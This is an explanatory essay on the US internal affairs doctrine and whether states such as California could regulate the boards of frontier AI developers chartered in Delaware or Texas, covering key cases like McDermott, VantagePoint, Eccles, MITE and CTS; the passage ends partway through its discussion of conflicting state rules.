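# The internal affairs doctrine and state power over corporate boards: who could set governance rules for frontier AI developers

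## Who decides how a corporation's board is made up?

Corporate law in the United States is mostly state law. People form a corporation by filing a founding document with a state, and that state's law governs the company's board of directors, wherever the company has its offices, workers or customers. Lawyers call this rule the internal affairs doctrine. It matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because it affects which governments have the legal power to change how their boards work, and a developer's headquarters is usually not in the state where it incorporated.

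### Charters, boards and duties

A corporation's founding document is its charter, which statutes also call a certificate or articles of incorporation. The state that accepts it is the chartering state, or state of incorporation. A charter names the company, creates its shares and fixes the votes each class of share carries. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, but do not run the business. The directors, acting together as the board, appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approve the biggest decisions.

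Shares usually carry one vote each, but a corporation's charter can depart far from that. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the federal securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of common stock. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single Class F share, for an entity that the seven co-founders control, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Members of the public who buy Class A shares get one vote per share, so on those matters they cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points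 out, and has influence through the directors it chooses.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to take care over decisions and to put the interests of the corporation and its shareholders ahead of their own. These duties can force directors to accept an outcome they dislike. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. He argued that Musk's price was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate.

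A public benefit corporation loosens that constraint. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter, according to Anthropic's filing. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Because there is no agreed measure of that good, the duty leaves the board a great deal of discretion. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to judge its own success.

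Shareholders pick the directors, the charter allots the votes, and the chartering state decides what a charter may contain. Delaware sets few of these rules in advance. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law*, a teaching text on corporate law, describes the state's corporate law as a short set of default terms, most of which a company can change in its charter, backed by fiduciary duties and a capable judiciary. Stock exchanges add conditions for companies that list shares. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from that requirement. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

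### Why so many charters come from Delaware

A company need not do any business in the state that charters it, but this option was of little use in the first half of the nineteenth century. According to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, corporations at that time operated almost entirely inside the state whose legislature had created them, and which state's law to apply was hardly ever a question. Railroads later spread businesses over several states, and New Jersey then began to offer charters to any company willing to pay for one.

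Companies had a reason to pay for a charter from another state. New York and other industrial states had barred their own corporations from owning stock in other corporations, to try to break up cartels. A company could escape the ban by getting a charter in a more permissive state and, as Open Casebook stresses, it didn't have to move any people or assets. New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, and Delaware took over the business of selling charters to out-of-state companies.

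Delaware has kept its lead in incorporations. The Delaware Division of Corporations, in its *Division of Corporations 2024 Annual Report*, put the state's share of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies by revenue, at 66.7%. The *Division of Corporations 2025 Annual Report* again puts that share at over two-thirds and reports 2.28 million legal entities of all kinds. Only one Fortune 500 company has its headquarters in Delaware, according to a count cited in *Dormancy and Delaware*. Delaware's share of US initial public offerings fell from 81.4% in 2024 to nearly 70% in 2025.

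The Division, which is promoting its own service, gives four reasons for the state's popularity: a flexible corporate statute, the specialist Court of Chancery, lawyers who know the law well, and a filing office that can process most documents in as little as 30 minutes. The Harvard note gives a similar but less flattering explanation: the law largely satisfies executives, the court decides quickly, and a council of corporate practitioners in effect settles every amendment to the statute. Scholars have argued since the 1970s over whether competition for charters improves corporate law or sets off a race to the bottom. By 2022, chartering brought in more than 28% of Delaware's net revenue, so the legislature has an obvious reason to be cautious about making demands on boards that companies would pay to avoid.

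### The internal affairs doctrine

Delaware can sell charters nationwide only because other states respect them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the chartering state governs relations among a corporation and its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company has its headquarters, staff or customers.

If a bakery chain has a Delaware charter and all its shops in Ohio, Delaware law governs a shareholder's claim that the directors enriched themselves in a property deal, even before an Ohio judge. Ohio law still decides what the chain must pay its bakers and how clean it must keep its kitchens. Under Ohio's statutes, the chain is a "foreign corporation", a term that covers corporations from other US states as well as from other countries. OpenAI has a Delaware charter, so it is a foreign corporation in California in the same sense.

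This gives founders unusual freedom. Open Casebook notes that many other countries apply their own corporate law to any company headquartered on their territory. In ordinary contract cases, American courts generally refuse to apply the law of a state that has no substantial relationship to the parties or the deal, unless the parties had another reasonable basis for choosing it. Corporations don't have to meet this test. Every US state follows some version of the internal affairs doctrine, though its limits and constitutional standing are disputed.

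### Three kinds of rule

A legislature worried about the release of dangerous AI models could pass quite different kinds of laws. It could require every developer's board to include two directors with expertise in AI safety. It could require the board, whoever sits on it, to read a safety report and vote before each release. Or it could forbid developers to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it.

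The requirement for two expert directors is a board composition mandate, a rule about who must sit on the board. California adopted one in 2018, requiring public companies headquartered in the state to have a minimum number of women directors. The requirement to read a report and vote is a board-duty rule, which governs what directors must do in office. Fiduciary duties are also board-duty rules, as is the balancing that Delaware expects from directors of a public benefit corporation. The ban on untested releases is a conduct rule, which governs what the company does in the market and lets the company choose how it makes decisions.

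These differences largely determine which government may act. Composition mandates and directors' duties to shareholders are central to a corporation's internal affairs. Conduct rules are mostly outside them, and a state can apply its wage, pollution and injury laws to all companies that operate there, wherever they are chartered. *Dormancy and Delaware* therefore describes corporate regulation as divided among the federal government, the states where companies operate and the states that charter them. Board-duty rules are harder to classify. A requirement that directors approve a safety plan looks like corporate governance, but a state could include it in a product-safety law and argue that it protects the public rather than shareholders.

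A conduct rule works only if officials can say in advance what a company must do and can check that it has done it. A composition mandate requires less of officials because directors make the judgements. But that also means it can't guarantee any particular decision, since two safety experts on a board of nine, for example, can lose every vote.

### The developers and their charters

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The business has had its present form since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (November 2025) describes it as a largely investor-owned Delaware public benefit corporation. The Foundation can appoint and remove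 the business's directors, and a safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a new product, according to the Delaware attorney general's account of the restructuring, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer (October 2025). OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, but its president, Greg Brockman, expects the company to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

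Two other developers, Anthropic and SpaceX, sold shares to the public in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) put Anthropic's proceeds in November at $81.3 billion, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX counts as an AI developer because it absorbed X.AI Holdings Corp., Elon Musk's AI company, on February 2, 2026 (the date is from the prospectus, as reported in Wealth Professional's *SpaceX begins launch sequence with historic IPO filing*). SpaceX's board is therefore now the top board for xAI, and SpaceX is chartered in Texas, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

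The table's entries for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon match the companies' annual reports for 2024. An entry would change if the company later reincorporated in another state.

| Developer | Legal form | Chartering state | Headquarters | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Delaware | San Francisco, California | Private |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Delaware | San Francisco, California | Public since November 2026 |
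| Alphabet (parent of Google) | Business corporation | Delaware | Mountain View, California | Public |
| Meta | Business corporation | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | Public |
| Microsoft | Business corporation | Washington | Redmond, Washington | Public |
| Amazon | Business corporation | Delaware | Seattle, Washington | Public |
| SpaceX (parent of xAI) | Business corporation | Texas | Starbase, Texas | Public since June 2026 |

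Five of the seven companies have Delaware charters, but none has its headquarters there. Four are based in California but chartered elsewhere, so under the ordinary rule California's legislature has no say over who sits on their boards. Microsoft and Amazon both have their head offices in Washington, but the state could set terms only for Microsoft's board because Amazon is chartered in Delaware. SpaceX is both chartered and based in Texas.

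The case for a law on these boards starts with their companies' effect on outsiders. A few private companies choose which models to train, when to release them and with what safeguards, and people who own no shares bear part of the risk. According to The Standard, Anthropic has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. A company's board is the first body with the authority to overrule its managers, and the law now leaves its membership almost entirely to founders and investors. Some of them have built in safeguards, but critics doubt that these will hold. Weissman, an OpenAI critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Open Casebook argues more generally that investors who dislike a company's charter can pay less for its shares or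 stay away, whereas strangers whom the company harms have no such choice. It adds that injury law and safety statutes protect those strangers imperfectly, so rules about a company's internal structure may have to make up the difference. This argument is strongest where legislators do not yet know enough to write a good conduct rule, which fairly describes much of frontier AI.

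## What does the internal affairs doctrine cover, and how firmly do courts apply it?

A legislature that accepted this argument and wrote a rule for developers' boards would quickly run into the internal affairs doctrine. How much the doctrine would limit the legislature depends on what counts as an internal affair and whether judges ever set aside the chartering state's law. Courts and scholars disagree about both.

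### How judges came to the rule

Judges created the doctrine in the 1860s. Before then they had little need of it, because hardly anyone could sue a corporation outside the state that had chartered it. Buccola's *Opportunism and Internal Affairs* explains that a plaintiff had to deliver the summons to the corporation's chief officer, and courts held that the officer lost his official character when he left the chartering state. The US Supreme Court removed that obstacle in 1855 in *Lafayette Insurance Co. v. French*. Policyholders in Ohio had served their summons on a local agent of an Indiana insurer, and the Court held that other states had to respect the Ohio judgment. Every state then passed a law opening its courts to claims against corporations chartered elsewhere that did business there.

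Courts readily heard contract and injury claims under these laws, but they continued to refuse shareholders' suits. In 1866 a Massachusetts court refused to order a railroad chartered elsewhere to pay a dividend to a Massachusetts shareholder. Two years later, in *Howell v. Chicago & North Western Railway Co.*, a shareholder who wanted cash asked a New York court to block a dividend that the directors wanted to pay in stock. The judge answered that New York would help its citizens collect debts from foreign corporations and would protect them from fraud, but its courts could not regulate "the internal affairs of foreign corporations". Buccola identifies this as the first time a court used the phrase in this sense. By 1885 a New Jersey judge thought the principle "almost too obvious for remark".

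In these early cases the doctrine mostly decided which court would hear a dispute. Courts dropped that use in the first half of the twentieth century. They now use the doctrine only to decide which state's law governs a dispute, a question known as choice of law.

### Why only one state's law?

The internal affairs doctrine lets companies shop for a charter, but courts adopted it before states began competing for charters, as Manesh shows in *The Contested Edges of Internal Affairs*, drawing on a history by the law professor Frederick Tung. In the middle of the nineteenth century, businesses still normally got their charters in their home state, and people saw a corporation as in many respects an instrument of the state that had created it. Judges in other states had little reason to rewrite terms that another legislature had granted. This explains the doctrine's origins quite well, but it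 is a weak reason for keeping the doctrine now that anyone can get a charter by filing a form. Competition for charters does explain why Delaware defends the doctrine so hard.

Modern courts usually say that a corporation needs a single set of rules. If one state treated an election of directors as valid and another treated it as void, nobody would know who ran the company. Buccola thinks this argument proves less than judges suppose, and he separates two kinds of inconsistency. A driver facing speed limits of 50 and 55 miles per hour can obey both by staying under 50, but no driver can obey both a maximum of 50 and a minimum of 55. Most differences between states' corporate laws are of the first kind, and American companies deal with them all the time. Voting rules are the main exception, because two ways of counting the same votes can produce different winners.

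If states set different rules for board composition, a company could comply with all of them in some cases but not in others. For example, if one state required two safety experts and another required three, the company could appoint three. But no board could satisfy both states if one required a majority of employee directors and the other banned employees from the board.

Buccola explains the doctrine by how easily shares change hands. If the law of each shareholder's home state decided what the shareholder could demand from the company, shares would be worth most in states that gave holders the strongest rights to withdraw money or take control. Shares would end up in those states, and companies could no longer rely on keeping the capital they had raised. An employee or an injured customer would have to move to another state to get the same advantage. In his account, this is why the doctrine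 covers shareholders but not workers, even though workers would also like predictable law. Buccola admits that he has found no document showing that the judges of the 1860s thought this way. His reasoning gives little support for objecting to a board rule based on where a company has its headquarters, because shareholders would gain nothing under such a rule by selling their shares across state lines.

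### Where internal affairs end

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, set out the modern position in its Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws (1971). A restatement summarizes case law and is not binding on its own, though courts often follow it. Under Section 301, courts apply the ordinary choice-of-law rules to corporate acts that an individual could also do, such as signing a contract or injuring a passer-by. Those rules generally select the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

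Section 302 covers the remaining issues, those peculiar to corporations. Under it, a court applies the law of the chartering state, except in the unusual case where another state has a "more significant relationship" to the events and the parties on the particular issue. Manesh reports that, according to the Restatement's official comments, the reasons for applying the chartering state's law are weaker when a corporation has little or no other contact with that state, but courts almost invariably apply it even then.

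The Restatement's examples of internal affairs include the election or appointment of directors and officers, bylaws, charter amendments, share issues, shareholder votes, inspection of corporate records, and mergers. Directors' fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders are also internal affairs. The doctrine does not cover employment, tax or product safety, since individuals also hire workers, owe taxes and sell dangerous goods.

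Some disputes belong partly to both groups. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the former chief executive of International Rectifier, a Delaware corporation based in California, claimed that the company had forced him out for complaining about possibly illegal conduct. Removing an officer is ordinarily an internal affair, but the California Court of Appeal applied California law because such retaliation affected the public as well as the company's governance. A chief executive who lost her job for warning about an unsafe AI model could try the same argument.

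Manesh argues that no statute or court has defined the doctrine's exact boundary, and that this leaves Delaware open to challenge. When Delaware's judges call a subject internal, they are claiming that no other state may regulate it, but other states don't have to agree. He quotes law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who interpret the doctrine much more narrowly. They think it covers only the economic relationships among shareholders, officers and directors, and excludes rules meant to serve general social welfare. On their view, a requirement that an AI developer's board include safety experts would not be an internal affair, because its purpose would be to protect the public.

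Manesh expects Delaware's courts to reject any such reading and to treat the make-up of a board as internal. The Restatement's list supports that position, since it includes the election of directors and makes no exception for rules with a public purpose. The narrower reading also has a practical weakness, because a legislature can claim that almost any corporate rule serves the public. The boundary could then come to depend on how the legislature worded its preamble.

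### How strictly Delaware applies it

Delaware's judges have followed the doctrine even when it meant permitting something Delaware law forbids. The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987). McDermott International was a Panamanian construction company with executive offices in New Orleans and no operations in Delaware. A 1982 reorganization made it the parent of a Delaware corporation and left that subsidiary with about 10% of the votes in its parent. The parent's managers could therefore cast those votes, for example against a takeover.

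Delaware and Louisiana both banned this arrangement, and the court knew of no US jurisdiction that allowed it. Panama allowed it for companies that had not registered with its securities commission or sold shares on its market. Two shareholders sued, and a lower Delaware court ruled that the subsidiary could not vote. The state's supreme court reversed that ruling and applied Panamanian law. It reasoned that directors need to know in advance which law governs their conduct, and that shareholders need to know what standards they can hold directors to. It also reasoned that holders of 89.59% of the Delaware company's common shares had chosen Panama's law when, after full disclosure, they offered those shares in exchange for shares in the Panamanian parent.

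The Delaware court refused to follow *Norlin Corp. v. Rooney, Pace Inc.*, a 1984 decision in which a federal appeals court had applied New York law to a similar arrangement. Norlin was also Panamanian, but its main place of business was in New York and its board met there. The Delaware court also declared that the US Constitution requires the doctrine in all but the rarest situations, a claim that many scholars reject. Manesh points out that the court did not need to decide any of this, because McDermott International had by then registered with Panama's securities commission and Panamanian law itself now barred the subsidiary from voting. The court said the question was too important to Delaware's corporate law to leave open.

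### California's section 2115

All of this assumes that the judge is free to choose which state's law applies. Under section 6 of the Restatement, a court must first follow any choice-of-law directive from its own state's legislature, within constitutional limits. Some legislatures have passed outreach statutes, which apply their state's corporate rules to corporations chartered elsewhere. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Rethinking the Internal Affairs Rule* explains that a court in such a state applies local law without any choice-of-law analysis.

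The directive must be clear, however. In *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd*, an investor used two sections of New York's corporate statute to bring a case about an English company, although English law allowed only shareholders on the company's register to bring such suits. According to LexBlog, the lower courts held that neither section displaced the internal affairs doctrine, and New York's highest court affirmed.

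Section 2115 of the California Corporations Code, which dates from 1977, is much more explicit. It applies to a foreign corporation in these steps:

1. The section exempts corporations with publicly listed shares.
2. The corporation must do more than half its business in California. The test averages the California shares of its property, its payroll and its sales.
3. California residents must hold more than half of its voting shares.
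4. If the corporation meets both tests, a list of California provisions replaces the corresponding law of the chartering state.

The section covers the annual election of directors, their removal without cause and their duty of care. It limits payments to shareholders, and gives shareholders rights to inspect records, to vote by class on mergers and to demand a buyout if they dissent. It also requires cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all of their votes behind one candidate so that a minority can win a seat. Before the section existed, a California regulator had forced cumulative voting on a Delaware corporation, in a dispute that reached the courts as *Western Air Lines v. Sobieski* (1961).

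These provisions protect shareholders, and none sets qualifications for directors. The section also would not apply to most frontier AI developers. Of the seven companies listed earlier, only OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and California could apply the section to it only if it met both tests.

### One merger, two results

*VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc.* (2005) shows how much can depend on which of two states' laws applies. Examen, a Delaware corporation with ties to California, agreed to merge with Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, opposed the merger. It owned none of Examen's common stock but 83% of its preferred stock, a separate class of shares with its own rights.

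Casebriefsco's *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* reports that Examen had 9,717,415 shares across both classes, and that VantagePoint's 909,091 preferred shares carried 1,392,727 votes, or about 1.53 each, because the company counted them as if converted into common stock. If VantagePoint held 83% of the preferred stock, there were about 1.1 million preferred shares and 8.6 million common shares. With all the preferred shares converted, there would be about 10.3 million votes, of which VantagePoint had roughly 14%.

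Caddell explains in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* that under Delaware law all shareholders would vote on the merger as a single class, in which VantagePoint had too few votes to block it. California law would have given the preferred shareholders a separate vote.

| | Delaware law | California law, through section 2115 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to approve the merger | A majority of common and preferred votes, counted together | A majority of each class, counted separately |
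| VantagePoint's strength | About 14% of all votes | 83% of the preferred class |
| Could VantagePoint block the merger alone? | No | Yes |

Examen sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery on March 3, 2005, according to the opinion reproduced on Leagle. It won on March 31, and the state's supreme court affirmed the ruling on May 5. The justices held that shareholder voting rights are an internal affair and that only Delaware law could determine them. As Manesh notes, they did not expressly rule section 2115 unconstitutional, although their reasoning suggested that it was.

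VantagePoint could not rely on the principle that courts obey their own legislature, because California's legislature has no authority over Delaware's judges. A California judge would be in a different position, so H2O's casebook note *VantagePoint v. Examen Inc* warns that the section "remains a live issue", especially in a California court. A company could therefore get two different answers to the same question, depending on who sues first and where, and the doctrine is supposed to prevent that uncertainty.

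The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2005) advised investors to negotiate for the protections they wanted and put them in the company's charter, instead of relying on California's code. A class-vote requirement in a Delaware charter binds the company under Delaware law. This approach is little use to a government that wants to protect the public, because the public is not a party to those negotiations.

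### FanDuel and the New York test

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has taken a somewhat softer position than Delaware's. *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors, LLC* (2024) concerned FanDuel, a fantasy sports company incorporated in Scotland and headquartered in New York. In 2018 it merged with the American arm of the betting company Paddy Power. Founders and other common shareholders then sued the directors and a group of preferred shareholders. According to Scottish Legal News' *New York appeal court reverses decision dismissing action*, they alleged a scheme to ensure that only the preferred shareholders would benefit from the merger.

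The trial court applied New York law. An intermediate appeals court ruled that Scots law governed and dismissed the fiduciary claims. The plaintiffs then asked the Court of Appeals to replace the doctrine with a test weighing each state's interest in the dispute. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that specialists in conflict of laws supported the plaintiffs, while corporate law professors defended the doctrine. The law firm Cooley (2024) filed a brief for 47 of the corporate law professors.

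The court kept the doctrine, but as a presumption that a party can rebut. According to Eilender, Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Internal-Affairs Doctrine Presumptively Applies, But Presumption Rebutted*, a party who wants New York law to apply must show both that the place of incorporation has only a minimal interest in the dispute and that New York has a dominant interest in applying its own law.

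Scots law applied even though FanDuel had strong connections to New York. *Court of Appeals Bolsters the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (New York Business Divorce, 2024) notes that the directors negotiated and completed the merger there, and that the company earned millions in revenue from the state. Facts like these bear on New York's interest, but they don't meet the other half of the test, which is whether Scotland's interest in the duties of a Scottish company's directors is minimal.

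The plaintiffs won a partial victory, because the court found that they had stated a valid claim under Scots law and reversed the dismissal (A&O Shearman, *New York Court Of Appeals Clarifies Application Of Internal Affairs Doctrine*, 2024). But the test is very hard to pass. If California's courts adopted it, and no statute required a different result, OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters would not be enough to displace Delaware law.

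### A rule or a standard?

Delaware's courts treat the internal affairs doctrine as a rule, which gives the same answer whenever its conditions are met, rather than a standard, which lets the judge weigh the circumstances. Their best argument is that directors have to know which duties they owe before they approve a merger, and under a standard they might find out only years later, at the end of a lawsuit. Jack Jacobs, a former justice of Delaware's supreme court, accepted as unavoidable that the doctrine extends a chartering state's law beyond its borders. He thought the way states' corporate laws fit together affects how efficiently the whole economy works.

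Critics answer that certainty limits flexibility. Buccola points out that judges gave up predictable choice-of-law rules for most contracts and injuries during the twentieth century to gain flexibility, so predictability alone cannot justify keeping one for corporations. Delaware also earns a large part of its revenue from charters, and several scholars whom Manesh cites regard its judges' position as self-interested. This possible self-interest is a fair reason for caution about the constitutional claims in *McDermott*, but it doesn't refute the argument about timing.

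Sterk (2026), in *Internal Affairs Revisited*, proposes a standard under which courts would usually defer to the chartering state but would also consider how other states with a material interest in the company protect shareholders. They would consider another state's law when a business has reincorporated (moved its charter to a new state), has incorporated abroad, or operates only in one state but has a charter from another. His best argument is that companies can now leave for places that claim to defer more to management, and that a strict rule requires every court to accept the move. He adds that courts have usually called the doctrine absolute only where applying it did not frustrate the policy of a more closely connected state. The two Delaware cases fit that claim poorly, because *McDermott* permitted votes that Louisiana, where the company had its offices, would have banned, and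 *VantagePoint* defeated California's policy outright.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a large company has customers, staff and shareholders in every state, so many states could claim a material interest. Sterk's three situations limit that problem, but they also limit what his proposal could do for AI governance. Frontier developers do not operate in a single state. He also wants courts to consider only policies that protect shareholders, and a law requiring safety experts would mainly protect other people.

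*Inside Out (or, One State to Rule them All)* (Lipton 2022) lists states' attempts to change companies' governance for the benefit of people other than investors, including diversity requirements for boards, among the developments that put pressure on the doctrine's boundaries. Another is the growing use of shareholder agreements that choose a different law. In *Pentacon BV v. Vanderhaegen*, for example, a federal court in New York applied New York law to fiduciary claims about a Belgian company because a contract among the parties required it. If investors can sometimes contract out of the chartering state's law, it is harder to argue that a corporation cannot function under any other. The reply is that those investors had agreed to the change and could tell in advance which law would apply, whereas nobody can predict how a judge will weigh several states' interests.

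A state legislature can avoid much of this argument by writing a clear outreach statute. Its own courts must then apply it, whether they regard the doctrine as a rule or a standard, unless the Constitution forbids it.

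## Does the US Constitution stop a state from regulating the boards of corporations chartered elsewhere?

The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs doctrine. It has praised the doctrine, and some of its language suggests that a state may not interfere in the internal affairs of another state's corporations. Delaware's supreme court took the position in *McDermott* and *VantagePoint* that the Constitution does require the doctrine.

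If the Constitution requires the internal affairs doctrine, even judges in the state that passed an outreach statute must refuse to apply it, and a federal court can block the statute before any company has to comply.

Three constitutional provisions could stop a state from regulating the boards of corporations chartered elsewhere. The Due Process Clause bars a state from treating people arbitrarily, the Full Faith and Credit Clause requires each state to respect the laws of the others, and the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states. Rubenfeld (1988) reports in *State Takeover Legislation and the Commerce Clause* that before 1982 scholars almost always discussed only the first two. Two Supreme Court cases about takeovers then moved the argument to the Commerce Clause.

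### Due process

The Constitution lets a state apply its own law to a dispute only if the state has significant contacts with the dispute, so that its choice of law is neither arbitrary nor unfair to the parties. In *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Shutts* (1985), Kansas courts had applied Kansas law to gas-royalty claims by landowners all over the country, although most of the leases had no connection with Kansas. The Supreme Court used this test to rule that Kansas could not apply its law to all of the claims.

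The test is not hard to pass. In *Allstate Insurance Co. v. Hague* (1981), the Court allowed Minnesota to apply its own insurance law after a fatal road accident in Wisconsin, partly because the victim had worked in Minnesota. California has much stronger links to OpenAI and Meta, which both have their headquarters there. The test would do more to restrain a state with few links to the company. Vermont, for example, would struggle to justify reorganizing Meta's board just because some Vermonters own Meta shares.

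The due process argument in *McDermott* is that directors need notice of the governing law. That argument is reasonable when a judge chooses the law years after a merger, but it has little force against a statute that defines which companies it covers and sets a compliance date.

### Full faith and credit

The Constitution requires every state to give "full faith and credit" to the public acts, records and court proceedings of other states. If California refused to follow Delaware's corporate statute, it would at first seem to clearly violate this requirement.

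For a time the Supreme Court came close to this view. In *Broderick v. Rosner* (1935), it required New Jersey's courts to hear a suit by New York's superintendent of banks, who was trying to collect money from New Jersey shareholders of a failed New York bank. The shareholders were liable under New York law, but a New Jersey statute obstructed such suits. Rubenfeld cites the case as one where the Court appeared to make the internal affairs doctrine a constitutional requirement.

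The Court later gave up that approach. Two states can both have good reasons to regulate the same event, and the clause provides no way to rank their statutes. A state may now apply its own law instead of another state's if it has significant contacts with the matter, so the clause restricts states very little beyond what due process already requires. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on the older cases in *McDermott* and, as Rubenfeld points out, did not cite *Shutts*, which the US Supreme Court had decided two years earlier.

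### The dormant Commerce Clause

The text of the Commerce Clause only grants a power to Congress, but the Supreme Court infers from it that states may not obstruct interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this inferred limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Its core is a ban on protectionism, which means a state may not favor its own businesses by burdening out-of-state competitors.

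The Court has also struck down a few laws that treated local and outside businesses alike. Under a test called Pike balancing, it strikes down such a law only if the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to the law's local benefits. The test is named after *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a case about an Arizona order that would have made a cantaloupe grower build a $200,000 packing plant in the state.

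Challengers have also argued more broadly that a state may not control business outside its borders, and that it may not expose a business to rules inconsistent with those of other states. If courts fully accepted either argument, a state would find it very hard to defend a board rule for corporations chartered elsewhere.

### Illinois and the *MITE* case

A tender offer is a public offer to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders, usually above the market price. A bidder can use one to take over a company whose directors oppose the sale. Congress passed the Williams Act in 1968 to make bidders disclose their plans. Over the next fifteen years, at least thirty-seven states adopted their own takeover laws, according to *The Unsung Death of State Takeover Statutes*, a Boston College casenote.

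Illinois had one of the stricter takeover laws. A bidder had to notify the state and the target company 20 days before its offer took effect. During that time the bidder could not discuss the offer with shareholders, but the target's managers could. The Illinois secretary of state could also hold a hearing and block an offer he found inequitable.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edgar v. Mite Corporation* (1982) sets out which companies this law protected. It covered any company in which Illinois shareholders held 10% of the class of shares that the bidder wanted. It also covered any company that met two of the following three conditions:

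- The company had its principal executive office in Illinois.
- It had an Illinois charter.
- At least 10% of its capital was in Illinois.

A Delaware corporation with no office in Illinois therefore came under the law if Illinois investors owned a tenth of its shares.

In January 1979 MITE, a Delaware corporation with its offices in Connecticut, offered $28 a share, about $4 above the market price, for all of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois corporation. MITE ignored the Illinois law and sued the same day in federal court to have it struck down. It won at every level, but the Supreme Court Justices disagreed about why. The table is based on the list of votes in the Court's syllabus, the summary at the head of the decision.

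| Reason for striking down the Illinois law | Justices who accepted it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The Williams Act preempted it | White, Burger, Blackmun | 3 |
| It directly regulated transactions outside Illinois | White, Burger, Stevens, O'Connor | 4 |
| Its burden on commerce was excessive under Pike balancing | White, Burger, Powell, Stevens, O'Connor | 5 |

Only the Pike reasoning had a majority, so it is the only one of the three that binds other courts. In that part of the opinion, the Court rejected Illinois's claim that it was regulating the internal affairs of Illinois companies. *Dormancy and Delaware* explains the Court's two reasons. First, shareholders in a tender offer sell to an outsider, so the sale is not an internal affair. Second, the law also covered companies that Illinois had not chartered, and Justice Byron White wrote that "Illinois has no interest in regulating the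 internal affairs of foreign corporations."

That sentence is the best support in any Supreme Court opinion for a constitutional version of the doctrine. If a state has no interest in the internal affairs of a corporation chartered elsewhere, there are no local benefits to weigh, and almost any burden on commerce is excessive. But the Court had already decided that tender offers are not internal affairs, so it did not need the sentence to reach its result. And because Illinois was claiming to protect investors, the Court had no reason in *MITE* to consider the benefit a state would claim if it regulated boards to protect its residents from dangerous AI models.

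### Indiana and the *CTS* case

Indiana wrote a narrower law, which applied only to corporations chartered in Indiana that had a substantial number of shareholders there. According to Rubenfeld, when a buyer's holding passed 20%, one third or 50% of a company's stock, the newly bought shares carried no votes unless a majority of the disinterested shareholders granted them. A bidder who acquired 30% of an Indiana company could therefore have no say in who sat on the board.

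In *CTS Corporation v. Dynamics Corporation of America*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an appeals court decision that had struck down this Indiana law on several grounds. The appeals court thought the law delayed tender offers by at least 50 days, although the Williams Act required bidders to hold them open for only 20. It also thought the law deprived shareholders in other states of the chance to sell to buyers in other states, and violated the internal affairs doctrine.

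The Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the law in 1987. Indiana placed no heavier burden on out-of-state bidders than on local ones. The Court also thought a state has good reason to promote stable relationships among those involved in the corporations it charters. It observed that a corporation is almost always governed by the law of a single jurisdiction, and that the national market in shares depends partly on this. According to *Dormancy and Delaware*, the decision is the Court's most significant recognition of the internal affairs doctrine.

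H2O's casebook material on *CTS* contrasts the coverage of the two statutes and includes a question about whether the decision makes the internal affairs doctrine part of the Constitution. It does not do so directly, because the Court decided only that Indiana could regulate its own corporations. The case did not involve another state regulating an Indiana corporation, so lower courts may treat the Court's remarks on that point as persuasive but need not follow them.

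### When two states' rules conflict

One of those remarks has caused most of the later argument. The Court said it had struck down state laws for exposing businesses to inconsistent regulation, but that Indiana's law created no such danger. If each state regulates voting only in the corporations it has chartered, each corporation has only one set of voting rules.

The danger a second state's rule would create depends on what the rule requires. If states set different minimums, such as for the number of safety experts on a board, a company can satisfy them all by meeting the highest.

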